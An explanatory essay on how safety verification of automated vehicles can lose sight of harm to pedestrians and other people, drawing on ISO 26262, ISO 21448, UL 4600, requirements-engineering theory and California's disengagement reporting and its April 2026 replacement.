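# How verification of system requirements loses sight of harm to the people affected

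## How a requirement is supposed to trace back to harm

Suppose a developer tests a car's pedestrian detector on thousands of people at marked crosswalks, and the car passes every test. On the road, the car hits a woman who steps out between two parked vans in the middle of a block, where the developer had never tested the detector.

Assurance is all the work that gives other people grounds to trust a system such as this car, including tests, design reviews and monitoring once the car is in use. Safety engineers organise much of this work around traceability, which means that someone should be able to identify the injury each technical demand on the product is there to prevent, and the demand that guards against each foreseeable injury. That trace has a gap somewhere between the woman and the crosswalk tests. Finding it requires distinguishing a few terms that people often use interchangeably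 in everyday speech.

### The basic terms

Harm means injury or other serious loss to a person. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, and it can exist for years without hurting anyone. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using the example of a pedestrian. A collision with a pedestrian is always possible in traffic, but the possibility stays latent until a car fails to slow down near one. If nothing then brings the situation under control, the pedestrian gets hurt. The pedestrian is also a third party, meaning someone the system affects who neither built it nor chose to use it.

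A requirement states what the system must or must not do in the world, such as "the car must stop for people in the road". A specification describes the system's own behaviour precisely enough for developers to build to it and test against it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) covers the safety work behind BMW's first automated driving system (the hardware and software that do all the driving while engaged), which operates in motorway traffic jams. One specification it gives as an example is that the system shall detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. This specification concerns a sensor's output rather than a person in the street, so engineers can check it on a closed track with a dummy.

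Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are right for the people and setting concerned. In the crosswalk case, verification succeeded because the detector passed every test. But nobody had validated the assumption that people cross at crosswalks, and more testing at crosswalks would not have shown that it was wrong. Finding the error required knowing where people cross the street, how often, and what hides them from view.

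The meaning of "validation" varies. Werling and colleagues use it more narrowly, for evidence that the design fulfils the top-level safety requirements produced by an earlier hazard analysis. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines it as assurance that the system will meet the acceptance criteria for the identified hazards with sufficient confidence. Both definitions start from hazards already identified, although the ISO text adds a separate evaluation of previously unknown scenarios.

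### From a possible injury to a car on the road

The usual form of the chain comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which engineers call ISO 26262. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes how a hazard analysis produces safety goals, which engineers refine into requirements, first for functions and then for particular pieces of software and hardware. A safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, then links test results and other evidence back to the goals.

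For the car that must stop for people, the chain starts with the harm the car could do, which is to injure someone on foot. Analysts list the behaviours that could cause this, such as braking too late or not at all for a person ahead, and pair each with a traffic situation. Werling and colleagues leave out the causes of these behaviours at this stage to keep the list manageable. Rain, for example, can make a late reaction more likely, but it does not change what the collision does to the person. They concede that they know of no method that is sure to find every hazard.

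Analysts then rate each hazard on the three scales in ISO 26262: how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises, and how well someone could still control it. The combined ratings give either an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or the label QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. Only hazards above QM receive a safety goal. In the rating table that *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) reproduces, a hazard in the second severity class is rated QM whenever its situation falls in the rarest exposure class, however hard it is to control. An estimate of how often people step out in mid-block can therefore determine whether there is a safety goal to protect the woman between the vans.

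If she does, the developer can still change the product, for instance by confining the car to motorways, where few people walk. Otherwise the goal becomes a top-level requirement that the car shall avoid a collision with a person in its lane.

That requirement needs a number, because no detector finds everyone. Werling and colleagues get one by multiplying along the path from situation to injury:

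injury rate = rate of the situation × probability that the car misbehaves in it × probability of a collision × probability of injury

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The calculation also needs an upper limit, which is based on human driving. At each level of severity, the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than manual driving does, by some safety margin. The illustrative rate for manual driving is 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours.

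The figures from here on are invented. Halving the 150 for the margin leaves 75 injuries per billion hours, and a tenth of that, 7.5, is allotted to people who step into the lane. In this example, someone steps out once in 10,000 hours, a car that fails to brake hits the person half the time, and three in ten of those collisions cause a severe or fatal injury. A car that never braked would then cause 15,000 such injuries per billion hours. To stay within 7.5, the car may fail to brake in at most one encounter in 2,000.

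That limit depends on the street as much as on the car. If people step out ten times as often as estimated, a car that just meets the limit will cause 75 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, which is the whole allowance for all kinds of crashes combined. Werling and colleagues also exclude collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent, so whether the woman is counted would depend on a judgement about her conduct and about whether the car could have stopped in time.

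Next, developers turn the limit into specifications for the parts and test those. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, the car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser range sensor), and it brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two people respectively. If their failures are independent, the combined system should miss about 1.1 people in 100,000. Showing the same thing by testing only the whole car would take around 100,000 stops without a failure. The smaller test is enough only if the encounters are representative and the failures are independent. If nobody in the sample came out from between parked vans, the result has little bearing on people who do. A van that hides someone from the camera will usually hide them from the lidar as well, so the misses would coincide. Werling and colleagues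 treat independence as a first assumption and analyse dependent failures in a later step.

The developer should decide whether to release the system by tracing the test results back to the safety goal, and from there to the expected injuries. In the BMW framework, the developer adds up the estimated risk across all hazard scenarios and may release the system if the total meets the criterion set at the start.

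Engineers then check the estimates against data from cars in use. If the fleet keeps encountering people mid-block, they should revise the exposure rate, and perhaps switch the system off on certain stretches in the meantime. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the robotaxi company monitors whether performance meets the metrics on which approval was based. This detects a car that falls short of the metrics, but someone also has to look at injuries and near misses to detect a metric that was wrong from the start.

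### What the three main standards count

Three standards give the chain its definitions for automated vehicles: ISO 26262, its companion ISO 21448, and UL 4600 from the American standards organisation UL. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set the wording of all three side by side. In condensed form it comes to this:

| Standard | Outcomes that count | Causes that count | Meaning of "safe" |
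|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Physical injury or damage to people | Malfunction, meaning failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent | No unreasonable risk |
| ISO 21448 | The same | Incomplete specifications and limited performance | No unreasonable risk from those causes |
| UL 4600 | Injury or death of people or animals; damage to property or the environment | No restriction in the definition | Acceptable risk, as the safety case defines it |

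ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both treat a risk as unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and both define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm to a pedestrian counts as much as harm to a passenger. However, ISO 26262 covers only harm caused by malfunctions. Software that freezes at a crosswalk while the car keeps moving has malfunctioned, but a car that misses the woman in mid-block has not if its designers intended it to look for people only at crosswalks. Werling and colleagues similarly point out that an analysis under ISO 26262 will not produce a safety requirement about potholes unless the product description already includes a demand to slow down for bad surfaces. ISO 21448 itself notes that the older ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe.

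ISO 21448 was written to cover what that assumption leaves out. It keeps the definition of harm but drops the word "malfunctioning" from the definition of a hazard, so any hazardous behaviour of the vehicle qualifies. The standard sorts the causes into an "insufficiency of specification", such as a specification that mentions people only at crosswalks, and a "performance insufficiency", such as a camera that cannot make out a half-hidden person at dusk. The parked vans are a "triggering condition", the circumstance that turns either weakness into dangerous behaviour. Under these definitions, the analysis covers the woman's injury, provided that somebody thinks of the vans or meets them in testing.

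UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, is broader still. Its scope includes interactions with people who are not operating the vehicle, such as pedestrians, and its central term, "loss", covers more than harm to people. It also highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle and its supporting services. By contrast, Koopman and Widen find no explicit demand in ISO 26262 to quantify net risk, the total expected harm across everyone.

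Under UL 4600, "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, and the developer writes that definition. UL states that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. One developer could define safe as fewer pedestrian injuries per mile than human drivers cause in the same city. Another could also require that no group of road users end up worse off. Both could write complete, well-formed safety cases, but the same car might meet one definition and not the other.

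Regulators have left some of the same questions open. Nolte and colleagues found that neither the UN regulation for cars with conditional automation nor the EU's rules for fully automated ones defines "risk" or "safety". Both define only unreasonable risk, as risk greater than that of a competently and carefully driven manual car. The first global rules for driverless systems followed in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring it in use (UN News, 2026). According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the drafts relied more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. The same records show that experts were still discussing in May whether "other road user" should include animals, and whether a car would then have to respond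 to insects.

### Two ways the chain could slip

Nobody can establish before release how many people a car will injure, so each link in the chain replaces a question about people with one that engineers can answer sooner. A proxy is a quantity that engineers measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure. The limit of one missed person in 2,000 is a proxy for injuries, and a reasonable one as long as somebody keeps checking it against what happens on the street.

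That connection could fail through a shift from harm to specification, where the developer shows that the car does what the document describes without considering who might get hurt. It could also fail through a shift from specification to performance, where the developer reports how well the detector scores, say 99.2 per cent of pedestrians detected, up from 98.9 the year before, but has no limit derived from a hazard to compare the score with. The two shifts together can be called drift.

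A crash alone doesn't prove either shift, because a car that meets the one-in-2,000 limit will eventually fail to brake for someone, and the people who set the limit accepted that. An injury would be better evidence of a shift from harm to specification if investigators found that the system had behaved as specified in a situation its hazard analysis left out. An approval based only on conformity to clauses that don't trace back to any hazard would also be evidence.

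Evidence of a shift from specification to performance would be a score that improves while injuries do not fall, or one that ranks systems in a different order from the harm they cause. A published score with no threshold is weaker evidence, because the developer may trace it back to harm in unpublished documents. If a performance figure keeps predicting injuries across different cars and cities, it is a sound proxy, and relying on it is not a sign of drift.

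## Why a system can meet its specification and still hurt people

Developers can satisfy a specification and still fail to meet the requirement behind it if they are wrong about how the machine's behaviour connects to the world. The computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out that connection in the 1990s.

### Assumptions about the world

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, but the software cannot detect entries. It detects only coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can only lock or unlock the barrier. The developers therefore have to assume that each push lets in one visitor and that nobody can push a locked barrier. If both assumptions are true, software that locks the barrier as soon as the number of pushes equals the number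 of coins will meet the zoo's requirement. If a teenager climbs over the barrier, entries can exceed payments even though the software has met its specification.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the general form, which in slightly different letters is:

D, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, S is the specification, and D is the assumptions about the world in which the machine will run. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from D and S alone. In the case of the woman between the vans, R was that the car stops for people in the road, S covered detecting people at crosswalks, and D included the assumption that people cross only there.

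Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, works through a case with higher stakes. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is very dangerous in the air. In simplified wording:

- R: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- S: the software enables reverse thrust if, and only if, it receives pulses from the wheel sensors.
- D1: the sensors send pulses if, and only if, the wheels are turning.
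- D2: the wheels turn if, and only if, the aircraft is moving on the runway.

If the aircraft touches down lightly on a wet runway and the wheels skid without turning, D2 is false. The sensors send no pulses because the wheels aren't turning, so the software keeps reverse thrust off, as S requires. The aircraft is then speeding along the runway without reverse thrust, which violates R.

Easterbrook counts two checks as verification: that the program satisfies S, and that S satisfies R provided D holds. Both succeed here. The software can respond correctly to every possible pattern of pulses, and the deduction from D and S to R is valid because it assumes D. A test landing on a flooded runway might expose the mistake in D, but someone would have to suspect that water matters before thinking to run it.

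The example comes from a 1993 crash in Warsaw, where a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway and caught fire, and two people died. Unlike Easterbrook's version, the aircraft's actual logic kept the reversers locked until the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs, and the left leg touched down nine seconds after the right. The failed assumption was that an aircraft on the runway rests on both legs. The aircraft was also landing fast with a tailwind, so the braking logic was only one of several causes.

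A false assumption does not always break the requirement, but it removes the guarantee that the requirement will be met. The turnstile developers may be wrong about climbing for years before anyone climbs. An assumption can also start out true and become false. Jackson points out that installing a machine may itself change the world around it, and that traffic patterns and human habits are especially hard to predict. For instance, if pedestrians learn that automated cars always brake for them, more of them may step out in mid-block. D therefore has to describe the street as it will be once the cars are there.

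Even if D is true, the deduction only establishes R. The zoo's requirement is about money, so a turnstile that crushes a child's fingers may satisfy both S and R. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, describes how engineers can use the requirements as premises in a further argument that a higher-level concern is met. That concern could be preventing injuries, but only if someone specifies it.

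This argument rests on logic alone and applies to any machine whose requirement concerns things it cannot sense directly. We need data to find out how often the assumptions are false and how many people get hurt as a result.

### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, distinguishes reliability from safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Such losses include wrecked equipment and failed missions as well as harm to people.

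One of her examples, the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, hurt nobody. When the lander unfolded its legs during its descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. But the software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a sign of landing, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software each met their requirements. In Jackson's terms, the false D was the assumption that a signal from the legs means the craft is on the ground.

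A system can be reliable as a whole and still harm people. Leveson describes a chemical plant that runs very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. Conversely, a train that stops whenever a sensor fails may run late every day without endangering anyone.

Her examples prove that neither reliability nor safety implies the other, since one counterexample in each direction is enough. But reliability can still affect safety. If a car's brakes sometimes fail, making them more reliable will prevent injuries.

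In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson makes the much stronger claim that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She says that none of the hundreds she has seen over 40 years came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Her evidence for this frequency is her own experience rather than a published count.

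In a Communications of the ACM column, Leveson says that whenever people blame the software's logic for an accident, she finds inadequate requirements behind it. That claim depends heavily on how one classifies an accident. Jackson, citing an investigation that Leveson co-wrote, attributes the failures of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to relatively straightforward programming errors. If an analyst can always find a missing requirement behind a bug, the claim is close to true by definition. A fair test would have several analysts independently sort the same accidents, using rules agreed beforehand.

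### What an error rate leaves out

The shift from specification to performance involves a different mistake, as another of Leveson's examples shows. Strengthening a pressure tank makes it rupture less often, so anyone who counts only ruptures will record an improvement. But when the stronger tank does rupture, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

For a vehicle, the expected harm of a trip is a sum over all the situations it might meet:

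expected harm per trip = Σ (share of trips × probability of failure × severity)

Severity here is the average harm that a failure causes in that situation. An error rate is the same sum without the last factor:

error rate = Σ (share of trips × probability of failure)

Leaving out severity means treating every failure as equally bad. In an invented example, 99.9 per cent of trips are routine, and a failure in one has a severity of 1. The other 0.1 per cent are rare trips in which a failure has a severity of 1,000. Version A of the software fails in 1 per cent of routine trips and 10 per cent of rare ones. Version B fails in 0.5 per cent of routine trips and 20 per cent of rare ones.

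| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine failures per million trips | 9,990 | 4,995 |
| Rare failures per million trips | 100 | 200 |
| Error rate | 1.01% | 0.52% |
| Expected harm per trip | 0.110 | 0.205 |

Version B does nearly twice as much harm even though it makes about half as many errors. Per million trips, it has 4,995 fewer routine failures but 100 more rare ones, so it is more dangerous if a rare failure is more than about 50 times as bad as a routine one. Killing a pedestrian is far more than 50 times as bad as scraping a bumper.

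Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. In 10,000 trips chosen at random, version A would fail in about 100 routine trips and version B in about 50, which is a clear difference. Only about ten trips would be rare ones, and on average A would fail in one of them and B in two, which is too small a difference to show that B is worse on rare trips.

The example shows that an error rate and expected harm can move in opposite directions, but not that they usually do. If version B had failed less often in both kinds of trip, it would have caused less harm, however severe the failures in each were. To tell whether a real error rate is misleading, evaluators need to know whether failures became more frequent in rare, serious situations as they became less frequent in common ones.

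### What definitions of safety leave out

Even a correct figure for expected harm would not be enough for Koopman and Widen, who find four gaps in how the standards for automated vehicles define safety. In each case, they argue, the standards could rely on a human driver to do something that the machine must now do.

One reason is that public roads are an open world, where developers cannot list every danger in advance. ISO 21448 relies on developers finding enough of the dangerous scenarios before release. Koopman and Widen doubt this will work if most of the danger comes from a very large number of very rare hazards. Suppose there are a million hazards and each turns up once in ten billion miles. A fleet would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, but fixing a thousand of them would remove only a thousandth of these encounters.

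An automated vehicle must also enforce its own operating limits. Standards often define safety for a stated environment, such as dry motorways, and a human operator is normally responsible for staying within it. Without a driver, the vehicle must detect when it has left that environment, even if the cause is something its developers never considered. Koopman and Widen suggest that if the training data include too few people dressed in yellow, the system might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. In Jackson's terms, the machine would have to detect that D is no longer true, using sensors and software that its developers chose on the assumption that D was true.

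The vehicle then has to deal with roadworks and with drivers, police and fire crews who improvise, and its designers control none of this. A robotaxi that cannot determine what to do may stop in its lane, which lowers its own risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. According to Koopman and Widen, none definitively resulted in harm to a person, although the delays and distractions put people at risk.

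A system can also meet its specification but violate legal or ethical constraints. One manufacturer had to recall a driving system that it had deliberately programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen argue that such a system would probably remain unacceptable even if a study found that it improved overall safety by reducing rear-end collisions. Overall figures can also hide who is harmed, since total deaths may fall while pedestrian deaths rise.

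As the standards are worded, a definition limited to malfunctions, or to a stated environment, leaves out some harm, though it is less clear how much. Koopman and Widen chose their incidents to illustrate the gaps, and they acknowledge that many of these incidents hurt nobody and that human drivers make all the same mistakes. They also argue that stretching the existing definitions would not be enough, because companies that want cheap compliance have an incentive to read them narrowly. That prediction is plausible, but checking it would require looking at how companies apply the standards.

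Raji and Dobbe (2024) make a related objection to AI safety research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They examine a well-known 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which defines an accident as a case where designers had an objective in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". This definition judges a system against its designers' intentions. If the system does what its designers want and harms other people in a way the designers expected, the harm does not count as an accident under this definition.

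One of Raji and Dobbe's four cases is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. It produced more accurate recommendations but also led to a class action over the exposure of subscribers' private records. Raji and Dobbe use a wide sense of harm that covers this loss of privacy, as well as screen addiction and the treatment of poorly paid workers who label data. Another case, IBM's Watson system for cancer care, is closer to physical harm, though it is not an example of an injury. It shows the weakness of substitute data. Privacy law kept Watson from using patient records, so it drew on official guidelines and journal articles instead. The project at one Houston cancer centre cost 62 million dollars over five years and ended without doctors trusting the system enough to use it on actual patients.

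Raji and Dobbe are right that the definition excludes harm that designers accept. But Amodei and colleagues were defining accidents, so their definition did not have to cover every harm a system might cause. The omission becomes a problem when a developer treats the absence of accidents as proof that a system is safe for everyone. Four cases are too few to show how often developers do this.

### Replies to these arguments

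One reply to Jackson is that standards already require validation, which in his terms means checking the domain assumptions (D) and the requirements (R). ISO 21448 covers incomplete specifications, and UL 4600 requires developers to track safety indicators once vehicles are in use and to correct problems they missed.

Validation cannot be as conclusive as verification, though. Easterbrook calls it inherently subjective because two people may disagree about whether an assumption is true. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, a 2025 review, notes that it also relies heavily on knowledge of the setting. Leveson is harsher in her Communications of the ACM column, arguing that moving from testing to validation "only shifts the problem".

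That seems too pessimistic, because engineers can question some assumptions systematically. In van Lamsweerde's example, a controller releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver wants to set off. Analysts reverse the assumption and look for anything that could speed up the engine when the driver wants to stay put. They find that the air conditioning does, which makes an unwanted release very likely on hot days. They can then have the controller ignore increases caused by the air conditioning, or give the driver a release button. The method only finds causes that somebody thinks of, but *Beyond Normal Accidents* points out that engineers can prevent whole classes of accident without predicting every cause, just as a lifeboat is useful whatever made the ship sink.

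Developers can weight error rates by the severity of each failure, and ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 already define risk as a combination of severity and probability. The weights can be rough. In the invented example, developers only need to know that a rare failure is more than 50 times as bad as a routine one. Estimating how often the software fails in rare trips is harder, and developers may need to test those trips separately instead of waiting for them to occur. Van Lamsweerde adds that engineers have little support for handling requirements stated as percentages. Leveson distrusts estimates of failure probability altogether, because most count only random hardware failures and assume that those failures are independent. Her objection applies at least as much to an unweighted probability, which may rest on the same assumptions and also ignores severity.

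A more basic reply is that nobody could check a system without a specification. Leveson herself accepts that if there are no requirements, stated or assumed, any behaviour is acceptable and nothing counts as a failure. A specification also lets programmers do their work without becoming experts on runways or pedestrians.

Sometimes the remedy is a more exact description. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson argues that the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down exactly what "shut" referred to.

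## Disengagement counts as a measure of self-driving safety

A disengagement occurs when automated driving stops during a test because the system fails or the human test driver takes over. California has let companies test automated cars on its roads since 2014. Until 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company with a testing permit to report its disengagements each year. Newspapers used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. This figure is a proxy for safety, and the companies had a good deal of control over it.

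### What companies had to report

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition of a disengagement. A deactivation of the automated system counted if the technology had failed, or if the test driver had to take immediate manual control to operate the car safely. In a car without a driver, a deactivation counted if it was needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. Each report covered the twelve months to 30 November. Companies listed the type of road, who or what had ended automated driving, and the cause in plain language. They also reported the miles each car had driven in automated mode.

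The definition left the company to decide whether safe operation had "required" a takeover. In its first report, which covered 424,331 miles up to November 2015, Google counted 69 takeovers that its drivers had made for safety and left out many routine ones. Its engineers replayed the 69 in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them.

The usual summary figure is:

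miles per disengagement = miles in automated mode ÷ reported disengagements

In 2018, for example, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, reported 114 disengagements over 1,271,587 miles, or one every 11,154 miles. The table gives the miles per disengagement for Waymo, Apple and General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, calculated from their annual reports. These figures describe software that is long out of date.

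| Reporting year | Waymo | Cruise | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,154 | 5,205 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 118 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 145 |
| 2021 | 7,965 | 41,719 | 20 |

Waymo's disengagement rate rose almost fourfold between 2020 and 2021, to five times Cruise's. This may not mean that Waymo's cars got worse, because its test mileage also rose, from about 630,000 miles to 2.3 million, and the kind of driving may have changed.

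Apple's 2018 figure depends heavily on how disengagements are defined. Through June of that year, Apple reported practically every handover, 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. In July it began to report only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might otherwise have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. Over the next 56,135 miles it counted 28, or one every 2,005 miles. The distance per reported disengagement rose about 6,000-fold, and changes in the cars could plausibly explain only a tiny part of that. The narrower definition was arguably better because it was closer to harm. But it made Apple's later figures impossible to compare usefully with its earlier ones, and the 1.1 in the table mixes the two ways of counting.

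### One car, two instructions

Suppose a company tests one self-driving car for 100,000 miles on the same streets with the same software. Fifty times, the test driver doubts that the car will cope. Left to itself, the car would have coped in 40 of these situations and hit someone in the other ten.

Suppose a company's self-driving cars travel 100,000 miles and meet ten dangerous situations. If the company tells its drivers to intervene at the first doubt, they take control 50 times, and the company reports 2,000 miles per disengagement. If it tells them to wait until they are sure, they take control ten times, and it reports 10,000. Waiting also leaves less time to brake. If an early takeover fails to prevent a collision once in 1,000 attempts and a late one fails once in 20, the expected number of collisions rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The instruction to wait therefore makes the published figure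 five times better while exposing people on the street to 50 times the risk.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who co-wrote *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, has long criticised the metric on these grounds: it rewards companies for discouraging their drivers from taking over. Internal targets can create the same pressure, a concern that Uber's ride metrics also raised. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koopman and Beth Osyk treat the car and its test driver as one system, whose rate of failure is a product:

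failures that endanger people = failures of the automation × share that the driver does not handle

They add that drivers tend to miss a larger share of failures as the car becomes more reliable, because people find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong. In another invented case, a car fails every 1,000 miles and its alert driver misses one failure in 10,000, which makes one unhandled failure every 10 million miles. A later version fails only every 50,000 miles, but its bored driver misses one failure in 100. Testing is now twice as dangerous, with one unhandled failure every 5 million miles, even though the software is 50 times more reliable.

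### Other distortions

A company can also improve its figure by choosing easier roads. A car might disengage once every 20,000 miles on motorways and once every 2,000 miles in cities. It would average about 3,600 miles per disengagement if it divided its mileage equally between them, and about 10,500 if it drove nine-tenths of its miles on motorways. The annual reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so outsiders couldn't correct for the mix of roads.

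Software changes during the year, so an annual average combines versions that engineers have since repaired with the latest one, which may have new faults. The reports did not have to identify the version. The descriptions of causes were also hard to compare, since what one company called a "perception discrepancy" another could call a precautionary takeover. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, called the data from the first years "fragmented".

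The small number of disengagements adds to the uncertainty. In 2021 the Chinese company AutoX ranked first, with a single disengagement in 50,108 miles. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9,000 miles per disengagement to nearly 2 million, which is too wide to establish that AutoX had a lower disengagement rate than Cruise, or even than Waymo in 2020.

### Do disengagements predict crashes?

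Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, analysed the early Californian reports. They found that the number of crashes correlated strongly with automated miles driven, as one would expect. They also found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control. At 35 miles per hour a car travels about 13 metres in that time, so even when the driver responds promptly, nobody is effectively in charge of the car over that distance.

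A larger study, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), covered 144 cars that drove 1,116,605 automated miles between 2014 and 2017. Their makers reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes, or roughly one crash for every 127 disengagements. The ratio ranged from one crash per 18 disengagements at Waymo to one per 572 at the parts supplier Delphi. Delphi's ratio is very imprecise because it had only one crash, but the spread is still too wide to safely use one company's ratio to predict another's crashes from its disengagements. The study also traced 64 per cent of disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and decide what to do.

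Neither result shows that a company with fewer disengagements per mile will later have fewer crashes per mile. Test data are also poorly suited to finding that relationship, because a takeover often prevents the crash it would otherwise predict. A company with bad software and very cautious drivers could report many disengagements and no crashes. A better test would replay each takeover in simulation, as Google did in 2015, estimate how badly someone would have been hurt, and check those estimates against later injuries.

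### Whether the count was worth keeping

The companies disliked the metric as well. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, published an essay, *The Disengagement Myth*, rejecting the idea that disengagements indicate whether a car is ready for commercial service. Waymo said the following month that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities and could not distinguish its system from its competitors'. Both companies had an interest in publishing less, but both ranked near the top on the metric, so their objections were not a response to poor results.

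These objections apply strongly to ranking companies by disengagements, but much less to using disengagements as an early warning. Injuries are too rare to provide that warning for a small test fleet. According to the California State Assembly, companies across the United States have reported 218 injury crashes to the federal road safety regulator since 2021, and only seven of those caused serious injuries. A company that keeps its routes and instructions fixed would notice a jump in takeovers after a software update long before it had enough crashes to compare.

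In October 2021, an automated car from the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could wrongly flag a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. An unexplained shutdown of that kind matters as a warning even when the car hits nothing, but an annual total of disengagements would have counted it the same as a nervous driver taking over.

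The reports were also public, and they named each company and described its failures. By contrast, companies choose what to include in their own safety reports.

The DMV first tried to improve the count. Its April 2025 proposal would have required monthly reports that gave the software version and sorted causes into fixed categories, such as motion planning or a pedestrian's actions. Companies would have had to report disengagements regardless of what their simulations predicted. These changes would have addressed several of the distortions, but not the instructions to drivers. The industry opposed the expansion, and California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the department replaced the count in December 2025.

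### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. The department writes in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. It accepted the industry's argument that drivers often disengage for routine reasons unrelated to a failure.

Part of the DMV's reasoning is doubtful. It describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation", including routine and precautionary ones, but the old definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The description better fits the DMV's 2025 proposal, which would have counted any takeover the driver thought appropriate. Companies did interpret the old rule in different ways, but the DMV could have addressed that by enforcing a single interpretation.

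Five regular reports have now replaced the disengagement count. Their timing comes from California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft of the testing rules before adoption, and its *Order to Adopt*, the final rules for deployed vehicles, meaning those in public or commercial use.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployed vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, if a person on board must be ready to take over |
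| Immobilised vehicles | None | Monthly | Quarterly, if no such person is needed |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Collisions | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |
| Mileage | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

The last column matters most for the public because companies never had to file disengagement reports for deployed vehicles, and Waymo alone drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

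#### System failures

The direct successor to the disengagement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. The California DMV defines the failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of that work. During testing, a company reports a failure only when a test driver takes over in response.

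This removes many harmless takeovers, but it may also remove some of the most important ones. Suppose a test driver brakes for the woman between the parked vans. The old rule counted that takeover because safe operation required it. Under the new rule, as under ISO 26262, a company that had designed its car to look for people only at crosswalks could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The form lists the actions of other road users, weather and construction among the possible causes, which suggests that the DMV intends a broader reading, but the definition leaves this unclear.

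The measure therefore still reflects harm only indirectly. A report includes the time, place and cause, but not how badly someone might have been hurt. Companies can no longer leave out a failure because a simulation predicted a harmless outcome, which is an improvement. But they can still tell drivers to wait before taking over, and a failure that the car recovers from by itself produces no report. A shutdown like Pony.ai's in a car without a driver also produces no report unless the car then hits something or gets stuck.

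#### Immobilised vehicles

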